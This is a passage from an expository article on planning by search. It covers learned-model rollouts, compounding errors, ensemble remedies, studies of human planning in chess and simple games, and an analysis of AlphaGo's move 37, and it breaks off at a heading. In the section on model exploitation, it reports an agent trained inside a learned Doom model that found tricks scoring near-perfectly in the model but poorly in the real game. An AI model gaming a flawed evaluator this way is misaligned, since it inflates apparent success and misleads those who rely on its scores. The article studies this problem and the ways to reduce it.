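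The method can average good action sequences into a bad one. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the best sequences may include both routes, and their average runs into the obstacle until later rounds settle on one side. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* also criticises random sampling for the amount of computation it needs, since a neural network model can supply gradients, which show how to change each action to raise the predicted reward.

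### How small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with 99% probability, and the errors are independent. A 50-step rollout then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of containing no error, while a 10-step rollout has about a 90% chance. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step would increase the chance for 50 steps to 95%.

Real errors are usually not independent, because the model takes each prediction as the input for the next. An arm that the model places a centimetre too far to the left may miss a cup in the next step, and everything after that is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account of the field, gives a rule for how fast such errors can grow. Let ε be the largest error in a single step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can widen the gap between two nearby states. After H steps, the error is at most about

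ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

With ε at 0.01 and H at 50, the limit is 0.1 if L is 0.9, and 11.6 if L is 1.1. If L is 1, the errors add up to 0.5. These are worst cases, but they show why the same model error can be harmless in one task and ruinous in another. A pendulum with friction comes to rest from any starting position, so L is below 1, while a pole balanced on its end falls further from upright at every step. Lambert and Pister (2022) found a similar pattern in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* when they varied the system, the data and the training of the model. The system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the error.

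### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the rollout with the highest score. That score may be high because of an error in the learned model, just as a move can look best because its simulations were lucky.

Suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.30 and the model predicts it correctly. The planner also considers unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0, and the model's prediction errors for them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. With ten such plans, there is about a 1% chance that at least one looks better than the familiar plan. With 1,000, the chance is about 74%. The model is equally accurate in both cases, and only the amount of search differs. The cross-entropy method can make this worse, because after each round it draws more sequences close to those that scored well, including any that did so by mistake.

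*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem model exploitation. For example, in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a network to predict what happens next, and then trained the agent entirely inside this network. In early experiments, the agent discovered movements that kept the imagined monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but neither trick works in the real game.

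They then varied how much randomness the model adds to its predictions, a setting known as temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random play in the real game. This gap came partly from exploitation and partly from the agent having no reason to learn to dodge, because the imagined monsters never shoot at that setting, whatever the agent does. A higher temperature adds randomness, so the monsters do shoot, and tricks that depend on an exact sequence of predictions stop working. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, though its scores varied widely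 from game to game. Too much randomness made the task so hard that the agent learned less.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned a fixed policy inside the model instead of planning at each decision. Training still selects behaviour the way planning does, by keeping whatever scores best in the model. In both cases, an observer sees an odd action with an excellent predicted result. With a learned model, the observer cannot tell from that prediction alone whether the action exploits an error in the model or is a real discovery.

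### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start short rollouts from many situations the agent has actually encountered and train a policy on the results. Their method needed less real experience than earlier methods with learned models, and it eventually performed as well as the best methods without one. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed entirely. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends this method by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

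*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that short rollouts greatly reduce the error in the predicted reward but can make the policy short-sighted, because the planner ignores rewards after the cut-off. A planner can add a value estimate at the end of the rollout, as MuZero does, but that estimate has its own errors, as in the truncated backgammon rollouts.

Another remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner called PETS that uses five networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the same data. The networks agree where data are plentiful but tend to disagree where data are scarce, because each extrapolates differently. Each network also predicts a range of outcomes instead of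 a single one, to allow for real randomness in the system. PETS searches for action sequences with the cross-entropy method and scores each sequence by its average reward over 20 simulated trajectories, spread over the five networks.

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated control tasks. In the half-cheetah task, where a two-legged figure must learn to run, PETS needed 8 times less experience than one leading method without a model and 125 times less than another. These figures measure the benefit of having a model. To measure the benefit of handling uncertainty, they also ran the planner with simpler models. A single network that predicted one definite outcome did worst. Adding either the range of outcomes or the set of five networks clearly improved the results, and using both was best in every task except balancing a pole.

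Averaging the predictions of several models weakens one model's overestimate but may not remove it, so a planner can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models. Suppose five models predict rewards of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for one plan, and 4, 5, 13, 18 and 20 for another. If the planner used only the last model, the second plan would look almost twice as good. The second plan is still ahead on average, by 12 to 10, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 6.5, compared with 0.6 for the first. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the first plan scores 9.4 and the second 5.5. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) builds on PETS and uses uncertainty to guide planning in a similar way.

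A penalty also rules out some good plans, because the planner can't distinguish an unfamiliar plan that works from one that only seems to. This makes the planner more reliable but less likely to find new kinds of plans. MuZero's prior has a similar effect, as He and colleagues point out, although it contains no explicit measure of uncertainty. The five networks can also agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same experience and can share a mistake about situations it doesn't include.

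### World models and robots in 2026

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, concludes that several of these remedies are useful but that none eliminates the problem. Models that predict video have it too, because they build each frame on their own earlier ones and the picture drifts away from reality. The survey describes long rollouts without correction as inherently brittle in tasks with rich images and physical contact. For example, a hand that is a few millimetres off may push an object instead of gripping it, which leads to a very different outcome.

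This is a reason for robot planners to use a hand-written physics simulator instead of a learned model. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) combines such a simulator with Octo, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Octo learned mostly by imitation and does not look ahead. The planner uses Octo's suggestions as priors in a tree search, and each branch is a short series of movements that the simulator carries out.

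On five sets of simulated household-style tasks, tree search raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points over Octo alone. Ren and colleagues then added a small network that estimates the value of each state. With a search limit of 600 seconds per attempt, the success rate was 87.4% both with and without this network. Many of the remaining failures were searches that ran out of time near the root, where every option was still far from success and the value network gave them all similar, low scores. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, the success rate was 91.6% with the network and 88.4% without it. Each figure is based on 500 attempts, so this difference could still be due to chance.

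The evidence for the larger gain from search is much stronger, but the test conditions were favourable. Ren and colleagues tested the planner in the same simulator it used for planning, so its model had no errors. A real robot would have to cope with differences between the simulator and the world, and might not have ten minutes for each task.

Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoid the delay by searching only during training. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, they train a robot to pack shelves and stack objects, tasks in which a badly placed first object can leave no room for the last one. Their system, DISCO, runs MCTS in a physics simulator. To handle continuous actions, it lets the number of branches at a node grow slowly with the node's visits, a technique called progressive widening. If the limit is the square root of the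 visit count, a node with 100 visits can have 10 branches and one with 10,000 can have 100.

Like AlphaZero, DISCO trains a policy and a value network on its search results. The trained networks control a real robot from its depth-camera data, without a simulator or a search. Saha and colleagues report that the system did better than imitation, standard reinforcement learning and other search methods. When this robot leaves an odd gap on a shelf, the reason may lie in the searches used to train its networks.

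### Tree search with language models

A language model can also serve as the policy in a tree search, where each branch adds a step of reasoning to an answer. The state is the text so far, so adding a step gives the next state exactly, and the program needs no learned model to predict it. The search is difficult because there are many possible steps and an unfinished argument is hard to judge.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had run into both difficulties while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It had hoped to repeat AlphaZero's cycle of search and training. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so DeepSeek limited the number of branches at each node, which could leave the search stuck with a mediocre line of reasoning. It also struggled to train a value network that could reliably judge partial answers, which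 left the search poorly guided. DeepSeek did not achieve steady improvement through repeated search and training, though it did not rule out using tree search to answer individual questions.

AlphaProof did make this cycle work in mathematics, where Lean checks every step. Arguments in ordinary language can't be checked this way. Puzzles with fixed rules are more like AlphaProof's case. Oren and colleagues tested their parallel tree search on tasks that included a language model playing Sokoban, and they report that its play improved as they ran more simulations in parallel. They compared their method mainly with other ways of running tree search in parallel, so the result doesn't show whether search would also help a language model with open-ended questions.

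## How people look ahead

People also choose by imagining what might follow an action, but their search leaves no record of positions and visit counts, so psychologists have to infer it. They ask players to think aloud, or write a program that plans in a certain way and check how well it predicts what people do. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and describes tree search as its main framework. Much of the early evidence came from chess.

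### What chess masters recognise and what they calculate

In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave players of different strengths a chess position and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. World-class grandmasters and amateurs searched to about the same depth and looked at similar numbers of positions. Even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations. They differed from amateurs mainly in how quickly they turned to the good moves.

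De Groot also had players memorise positions and set them up again, and the stronger players placed more pieces correctly. In 1973 Chase and Simon repeated the test with both real and scrambled positions, and found that players remembered the real ones better. They concluded that players store a position as a set of chunks, which are small familiar patterns of pieces. On their theory, recognising a chunk quickly gives a master useful information, such as which moves deserve attention, so a short search is enough. Recognition thus guides the master's search much as the prior guides AlphaZero's.

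Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated de Groot's think-aloud experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels. Each had up to 30 minutes for one of de Groot's positions. The table gives the averages. Depth counts each side's turn as one step.

| Level (average Elo) | First moves considered | Positions mentioned | Average depth | Minutes before calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
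| Masters (2,317) | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Experts (2,101) | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Class A (1,903) | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Class B (1,699) | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The number of positions players examined did not differ reliably between skill levels, which matches de Groot's finding. But masters considered fewer first moves and examined more positions after each one, about 18 compared with about 9 for Class A players. Masters also searched deeper on average, although only their gap with Class B was statistically reliable. Depth rose by about 0.6 steps for every 200 Elo points and accounted for about 19% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move.

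Search depth may stop increasing among the strongest chess players. Gobet cites a 1990 study by Saariluoma in which masters solving tactical problems searched an average of 52 positions and 5.1 moves deep, while international masters and grandmasters averaged only 23 positions and 3.6 moves. Other researchers found very different figures, including an average of 13.8 moves for grandmasters. Think-aloud studies also capture only what players put into words.

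Psychologists still disagree about how much of a master's strength comes from search. Several studies found that a shortage of time hardly hurt masters, though it should hurt them badly if their strength came mainly from search. Others found that time pressure, or having to count backwards while playing, affected experts more than novices. Holding argued that Chase and Simon had underrated search. Chabris and Hearst made a similar case in 2003, and Gobet replied to it in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

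The two explanations are compatible. *Pattern recognition makes search possible* defends the chunking theory against Holding. It concedes that the original version made chunks too small and underestimated how fast experts store them in long-term memory, but still treats recognition as central. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet suggests that chunks grow into templates, which are larger patterns with open slots for details. Templates let a player store new information quickly and search through familiar types of position as well as single moves.

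### Judging a game before playing it

A beginner has no such stock of patterns. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied what people do in that situation. They made 121 two-player board games by varying the rules of tic-tac-toe, such as the size of the board and the number of pieces in a row needed to win. In some games, the player who completes a row loses. Over 1,000 people took part, and almost all the games were new to them.

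In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game, saw an empty board and had to think for at least a minute. They then estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. The two answers give the first player's expected payoff, on a scale from −1 to +1:

payoff = P(no draw) × [P(win if no draw) − P(loss if no draw)].

If someone expects 40% of games to end in a draw and the first player to win 75% of the rest, their estimate of the first player's payoff is 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.3.

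Collins and colleagues tried to predict these judgements with a program they call the Intuitive Gamer. It looks one step ahead and scores each legal move by the line the move would build, the opponent's line it would block and its distance from the centre. Building a line of three adds 2³ = 8 to the score, and blocking one adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The program picks each move with probability proportional to e raised to its score, so if we ignore the smaller terms, it is about ten times as likely to build a line of three as to block one.

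The program evaluates a whole game by playing it against itself about six times and averaging the results. These rollouts follow a fixed policy, and the program doesn't build a search tree. Collins and colleagues compared this program with others that choose their moves differently.

| Program | How it chooses moves | Variance in people's judgements explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | One step ahead, with some randomness | 81% |
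| Expert Gamer | Search about five steps deep | 65% |
| MCTS | Tree search with 10,000 expansions | 60% |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | One step ahead, always the highest score | 53% |
| Random Gamer | Any legal move with equal probability | 47% |

The Intuitive Gamer predicted participants' average judgements about as well as half of the participants predicted the other half's (82%), so it had little room to improve. It evaluated almost 10,000 times fewer positions than MCTS and about 500 times fewer than the Expert Gamer.

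Although MCTS is a much stronger player than the Intuitive Gamer, these percentages measure only how well each program predicts people's judgements. Participants had to assume that both players would play "reasonably", so it made sense to forecast ordinary play, whereas MCTS estimates the result of nearly perfect play. That result still explained 62% of the variance in people's judgements across the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could estimate it.

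Collins and colleagues inferred the figure of six imagined games from how much people disagreed. If wins and losses are equally likely and there are no draws, an average over six games has a standard error of 0.41, so two people who imagine the same kind of play can reach quite different verdicts. With 100 games each, the standard error would be 0.1 and they would nearly agree. The observed disagreement best fitted five to seven games per person, or about four if some imagined games stop early.

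In a second experiment, 302 people played some of the games against each other, each game only once. The program used only its one-step look-ahead, without simulated games, and was the best predictor of people's moves in 37 of 41 games. It did less well in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some games where completing a row loses. Towards the end of a game, programs that searched deeper predicted moves about as well as this one, perhaps because fewer moves are left to consider.

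Another group of people watched recordings of these games and marked where the next piece should go. The Expert Gamer matched their answers less well than the Intuitive Gamer did, partly because it favoured strong moves that novices often find counter-intuitive. Even on a small board, searching a few steps deeper can lead to a move that a beginner would not expect.

All these results concern novices playing games of a familiar type. Collins and colleagues leave open whether the same kind of thinking extends to Go or chess.

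### How planning changes with practice

People look further ahead as they gain experience. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of tic-tac-toe played on a 4-by-9 board, where four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search completely.

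One model of a human player scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row with an open end. It then builds a small tree, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides. In one example, Black has two candidate moves with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and finds a reply by White that lowers that move's score to 0.3, so it turns to the second. UCT would average the bad reply with earlier results and need more visits before switching to the second move.

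The model also includes human limitations. It drops branches with low scores, adds random errors to its evaluations and sometimes misses a pattern, as an inattentive player might. With settings fitted to each person, it predicted 41% of the moves that were not used in the fitting. People familiar with the game could tell its play from human play only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

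The planning model still misses some regularities in people's moves. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained a network on moves from more than 10 million games played on a phone app. The network gave the moves people played a probability about 35% higher, on a geometric average, than the planning model did. Because of the differences, the researchers added a bias in opening moves to the planning model and changed how it handles the end of the game, among other revisions.

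Van Opheusden and colleagues used their model to study what improves with practice. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, and their ratings rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked patterns. The players did not get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. Among 1,000 users of the phone app, players also planned more deeply and overlooked fewer patterns. Their judgement of the patterns' worth improved as well, having started lower than the first group's.

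In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned deeper when they had more time, but they played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper.

The model's estimate of planning depth is four to six steps, more than participants reported and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking this literally. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and its errors add up along a branch, so it plans only the first few moves precisely. When they made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the decision, the estimated depth fell but still increased with practice.

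Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in the old debate over recognition and search and describe its game as novel and relatively simple. This limits what the study can show about chess. Chess and Go have many patterns that people learn only through long experience or teaching, and van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect such knowledge to matter more there. In their memory test, better players were also better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions, which points to recognition. A player who recognises these patterns faster has time to evaluate more positions and so plan deeper.

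### Fitting the effort to the problem

People seem to adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), people traced a path on a phone screen through all the gems on a grid, without visiting any point twice. They could solve the easiest problems by always going to the nearest gem. In others, that led to a dead end, and they had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The analysis covers 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 problems.

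Eluchans and colleagues compared each first attempt, up to the point where the player turned back, with eight programs that planned one to eight gems ahead. The best match was usually the shallowest program that could solve the problem. A planner that looked only as far ahead as each problem required described people better than one with any fixed depth. But when the researchers let the programs make random errors, a fixed depth of eight fitted about as well. The study doesn't explain how people know the required depth. They may judge it from a first look at the grid, or start with a short plan and extend it until it works.

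Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe a study in a more natural setting, 12.5 million online chess games on Lichess. The study used Stockfish to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each position. Players spent more time where the benefit was larger, and this tendency was stronger in better players. A program that runs a fixed number of simulations per move, as AlphaGo Zero did during training, does not adjust in this way.

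### Stopping at a loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave people a series of choices in which each step won or lost money. When people thought through a sequence and reached a large loss, they stopped evaluating it. This shortcut could make them miss the best plan, which sometimes began with a large loss.

Suppose one route loses 70 points and then wins 100 and 20, for a total of 50. Another loses 10 and then wins 20 and 10, for a total of 20. A planner who adds up both routes takes the first route. Someone who stops looking ahead at the loss of 70 never gets to the gains and takes the second.

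Not planning past a large loss saves effort, and it does little harm if such losses rarely lead to good outcomes. But Huys and colleagues found that people stopped there even when doing so was overwhelmingly counterproductive. They describe this as a reflex that the loss triggers. Loss aversion, which makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain, did not fully explain the behaviour, because a loss-averse planner would still count the later gains.

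Tree search has no such rule. MCTS judges a simulation by its total or final outcome, so an early loss does not end it. In AlphaZero, losing a queen counts against a move only if it lowers the estimate of the final result. MCTS may still neglect a good branch for other reasons, such as a low prior. A chess sacrifice also puts the loss before the gain, so the human reflex may help explain why people dismiss some sacrifices, although the experiment did not involve chess.

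### People and tree search compared

The table compares two groups of people with AlphaZero. The novice column describes the program that best predicted novices' judgements and moves, and the master column comes mainly from what Gobet's players said aloud.

| | Novices in a new game | Chess masters | AlphaZero in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | About six imagined games to judge a game; one step per legal move to choose a move | About 58 positions per decision | 80,000 positions per second |
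| Depth | One step for each choice | Five steps on average, about nine in the longest line | No fixed limit; greatest where results are good |
| Pruning | None among the legal moves | About three first moves considered | Few or no visits to moves with low priors or poor results |
| Source of evaluation | Simple goals taken from the rules | Patterns learned from play and study | A network trained on self-play, or the result if the game ends |

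The masters and AlphaZero differ most in how many positions they consider. The masters mentioned 4.8 positions per minute, while AlphaZero examined 4.8 million. Players who think aloud may leave out much of what they imagine. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues cite brain recordings from other tasks in which people simulated steps at about 0.8 seconds each, which would allow 75 positions per minute. AlphaZero would still be about 64,000 times faster. Their review also mentions much faster sequences of brain activity, with 0.04 to 0.2 seconds between steps, but it is unclear what these contribute to planning.

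People and machines both use intuition and calculation. A chess master recognises a few promising moves and then calculates their consequences. AlphaZero combines its network and its search in much the same way. *Pattern Recognition and Selective Search*, a comparison of AlphaZero with human chess experts, finds that both rely mainly on recognising patterns and searching selectively. It adds that AlphaZero searches more extensively but lacks some knowledge that experts use, such as memories of particular events and general facts.

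The difference in speed matters most for moves that recognition ranks low. The move with a prior of 0.0001 got its first visit after 111,000 simulations, which take AlphaZero less than two seconds. A master who followed the same rule at 4.8 positions per minute would need 16 days.

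## Why a good choice found by search can look wrong

Strong players judge an unfamiliar move from experience and check that judgement with a short search. A program can evaluate the move differently for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same move. Its programmers may have given it a different goal. It may count a benefit that is too far ahead for people to consider. A rule that usually holds may fail in this position, or the move's value may come from many continuations together.

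### Winning by a smaller margin

Go players tend to regard a move that gives up points as a mistake. But Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo with a reward of +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty.

Suppose a program can choose between a safe move that wins by one point in 97% of games and an ambitious move that wins by 20 points in 90%. On AlphaGo's scale, the safe move is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 and the ambitious one 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the program plays the safe move. Ranking the moves by average margin reverses the order. If every loss is by one point, the safe move gains 0.94 points on average and the ambitious one 17.9. The ambitious move's losses would have to average more than about 170 points before it ranked lower. A spectator who counts points sees the program give up 19 points of winning margin, but the safe move also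 cuts its risk of losing from 10% to 3%.

Players call such moves slack. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a commentator says that if anything about AlphaGo's play is abnormal, it may be how it plays when it is ahead. Thore Graepel of DeepMind then explains that the program maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. He agrees that a slow-looking move may be a sign that AlphaGo estimates a high chance of winning.

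Some slack moves don't make the win any safer. When a program is far ahead, many moves win almost every time, and the search may be unable to rank them. To distinguish a win rate of 99.5% from one of 99.4% by two standard errors, plain rollouts would need about 44,000 games per move. With fewer games, the choice is partly random, and the program can pick a move that loses points and is no safer. It does so because it gets no reward for keeping the points, not because it is cautious. A programmer could change this by adding a small reward for them.

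The same objective makes a program that is behind take risks. If a solid move is certain to lose by five points, and a reckless one wins once in 20 games but otherwise loses by 50, the program plays the reckless one.

### A cost that pays back late

Suppose a chess program captures a pawn with a knight, loses the knight on the next step, and captures a rook on the 11th step, counting each side's turn as one step. By the usual piece values, the program is two points behind from the second step to the tenth and three points ahead after the 11th. The masters in Gobet's experiment looked five steps ahead on average, so a typical master would stop looking ahead while the program was still behind. Some people would stop sooner, because they tend to stop planning when they see a large early loss.

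The program can find the sacrifice in two ways. Its search tree may extend far enough along this line to include the capture of the rook. Or its value network may rate the position after the fourth step highly because similar positions led to wins in training. In the second case, the program makes the sacrifice without ever simulating the capture.

Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, describes a possible example of a good Go move that looked wrong, from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. At move 15, AlphaGo made a peep, a move that threatens to cut between two enemy stones. Players usually save this peep for much later and never make it without first extending along the bottom of the board. AlphaGo added a supporting stone at move 29, and in Kierulf's view move 37 made the arrangement work. AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

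This doesn't prove that AlphaGo's search at move 15 had found the later moves. The program searches again at every turn, and at move 37 it was looking for the best use of stones already on the board. Strong play afterwards can make an ordinary or even poor move look far-sighted.

### Rules of thumb and their exceptions

A rule of thumb summarises many positions. Suppose a certain kind of move lowers a player's winning probability by two percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of three points across positions. If the effects are normally distributed, the move raises that probability in about a quarter of positions. A player who always avoids the move is right about three times out of four, but a program that evaluates each position separately can find many of the exceptions.

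AlphaGo often broke with convention. At move 13 of the same game, Kierulf notes, professionals would have extended at the bottom first, but AlphaGo built a position at the top. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, wrote commentaries on its games for DeepMind. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, he discusses a game the program played against itself. He says that professionals would find Black's block at move 13 soft, and assures readers that White's 20th move is not a misprint.

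If a strong program makes the same unconventional move in game after game, the convention it breaks may be wrong. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, give the example of opening with a stone on the 3:3 point, three lines from both edges of a corner. Few players did this at the time, but AlphaGo favoured it. Such a move may surprise players mainly because they are used to playing differently.

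AlphaGo's priors reflect human conventions, so when it plays a move that those conventions reject, the rest of the search has outweighed the prior.

### Moves that no single line justifies

The table gives invented winning chances for a quiet move and a sharp move, each with four possible replies.

| Opponent's reply | Our chances after the quiet move | Our chances after the sharp move |
|---|---|---|
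| First | 58% | 70% |
| Second | 57% | 68% |
| Third | 57% | 66% |
| Fourth | 56% | 48% |

A good opponent answers the sharp move with the fourth reply, which leaves us with 48%. The quiet move is better because it leaves us with at least 56% whatever the opponent does. But a commentator who overlooks the fourth reply would prefer the sharp move, and no single line after the quiet move would change their mind, because each one ends in a modest advantage. The case for the quiet move depends on all four lines. In the opening of a Go game, the opponent has more than 300 legal replies, though most are easy to dismiss.

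A stone that serves several purposes is hard to justify for the same reason. The opponent may be able to block any one of those purposes but not all of them. In each line a commentator shows, the opponent blocks one, so a sceptic can conclude that the stone achieves little.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black against Lee Sedol in the second game of their match in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Lee had left the table to smoke when AlphaGo chose the game's 37th move. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones, made the move on the board.

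The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line. The defender can extend along that line, and the two empty points between each new stone and the edge may become territory. In return, the attacker gains influence over the centre. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo played on the fifth. A defender who extends along the fourth line gets three points under each stone, which players conventionally considered too much to give away.

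Michael Redmond, a professional who had played nearly a thousand top-level games, was commentating in English. According to Manning's *AlphaGo*, a chapter in a programming textbook, he briefly took the stone off the demonstration board and looked around as if to confirm that he had the right move. The next day, he said he still didn't really understand the mechanics of it. Yet he praised the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening in his official comment on the game, quoted in Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*.

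In the film, Fan Hui, who had helped DeepMind prepare AlphaGo for the match, says the move was a big shock to him. He is sure that people would never play it because it is bad, but he cannot give a reason for the convention. "We don't know why," he says. He then calls the move very special because it made all the earlier stones work together like a network. This is an explanation of the fourth kind, in which a stone has many uses and no single line of play shows its value.

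When Lee returned, he thought for more than 12 minutes instead of the usual one or two. He later said he had considered AlphaGo merely a machine that calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says in a quotation on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

### One in ten thousand

The often repeated probability of one in 10,000 for move 37 is DeepMind's figure for the chance that a human would play it. In the film, a DeepMind researcher recalls that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would have chosen the move. The researcher checked AlphaGo's own data and found the one in 10,000 figure. DeepMind's statement after the match, which Google published on its blog, gives the figure with the same meaning, as does Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*.

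Google DeepMind's page is less exact. It says that the move had a one in 10,000 chance "of being used", without mentioning human players. A reader could take this to mean that AlphaGo itself would almost always have played something else, which DeepMind's earlier statements don't support.

The figure is almost certainly the policy network's prior for the move. It estimates how often strong amateurs would choose the move in that position, and doesn't directly measure how often professionals would.

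After 36 moves, a game of Go has usually reached a position that has never occurred before, so the network had to estimate the 1-in-10,000 figure by generalising from other positions. Researchers could test whether people play moves with such priors about once in 10,000 cases overall, but this would not establish the right figure for one particular move.

A prior this low is also less unusual than it sounds. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty. If the network gave the ten most likely moves a combined probability of 97%, the other 315 would average about one in 10,000 each. On that assumption, move 37 was one of many moves that a player wouldn't consider, most of them bad. Google gives the same one-in-10,000 figure for Lee's winning move 78 in the fourth game.

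### Evidence and reconstruction

The general procedure AlphaGo used to choose the move is public. The version that played Lee was newer than the one in the 2016 paper but had a similar design, so its search must have tried the move despite its low prior and then kept returning to it.

Explaining this particular choice would require the evaluations and visit counts for the move and its alternatives. Silver and colleagues published such a record for a move AlphaGo made in an informal game against Fan Hui, along with the most-visited continuation. Fan played a different reply, but after the game he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

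DeepMind later released commentaries on all five games against Lee. They include the program's real-time assessments, according to Garlock (2016) in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*. An assessment gives AlphaGo's estimate of its chances, but not the reason one move received more visits than another. Without the figures for the rival moves, outsiders have to infer the reasons from the program's design and the game.

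Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, makes the most detailed attempt to explain Move 37 from AlphaGo's design. Bailey argues that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its low prior. AlphaGo's fast rollout policy imitated human players, so the high value must have come from the value network, which had learned from self-play. A second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, might never have encountered such moves in self-play and so might not have valued them. Even the same trained program might have chosen differently, because the search involves chance and might not have tried the move at all.

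The argument that the move needed a very high value is too strong. Suppose the search has run 100,000 simulations and divided them equally between move 37 and a rival with a prior of 30%. With AlphaGo's constant of 5, the rival's exploration bonus is

5 × 0.3 × √100,000 / 50,001 ≈ 0.0095.

Move 37's bonus is practically zero, so its average must be about 0.01 higher than the rival move's to keep up, or half a percentage point of winning probability. A small advantage is enough if the search finds it early and it persists. Move 37 could also have been chosen because the search found problems with the rival moves.

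Bailey allows that the rollouts, as well as the value network, may have favoured the unusual move. A rollout begins after the search has played that move, so players who would never have chosen it might still win more often from the resulting position.

Bailey's point about chance is stronger. The program draws moves at random in the rollouts, not inside the tree as Bailey assumes, and many parallel searches update the same tree in an order that can vary. Repeating the search could have given a different result, especially if another move was a close second.

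Kierulf and Fan explain what the stone does on the board. They may be right about why the move was good, but their explanation doesn't establish what raised the move's average in the search.

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and he calls this a display of incredible foresight. In the film, a speaker presenting AlphaGo's search data during the first game says that its longest lines reached 50 or 60 moves ahead. If the same was true in the second game, the position a hundred moves later was outside the search tree. Some rollouts may have passed through similar positions, but their moves were chosen by the fast policy, which played weakly. More plausibly, AlphaGo's estimates favoured positions with a stone in that area, but the search had not worked out how the stone would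 eventually help.

### What stronger programs make of the move

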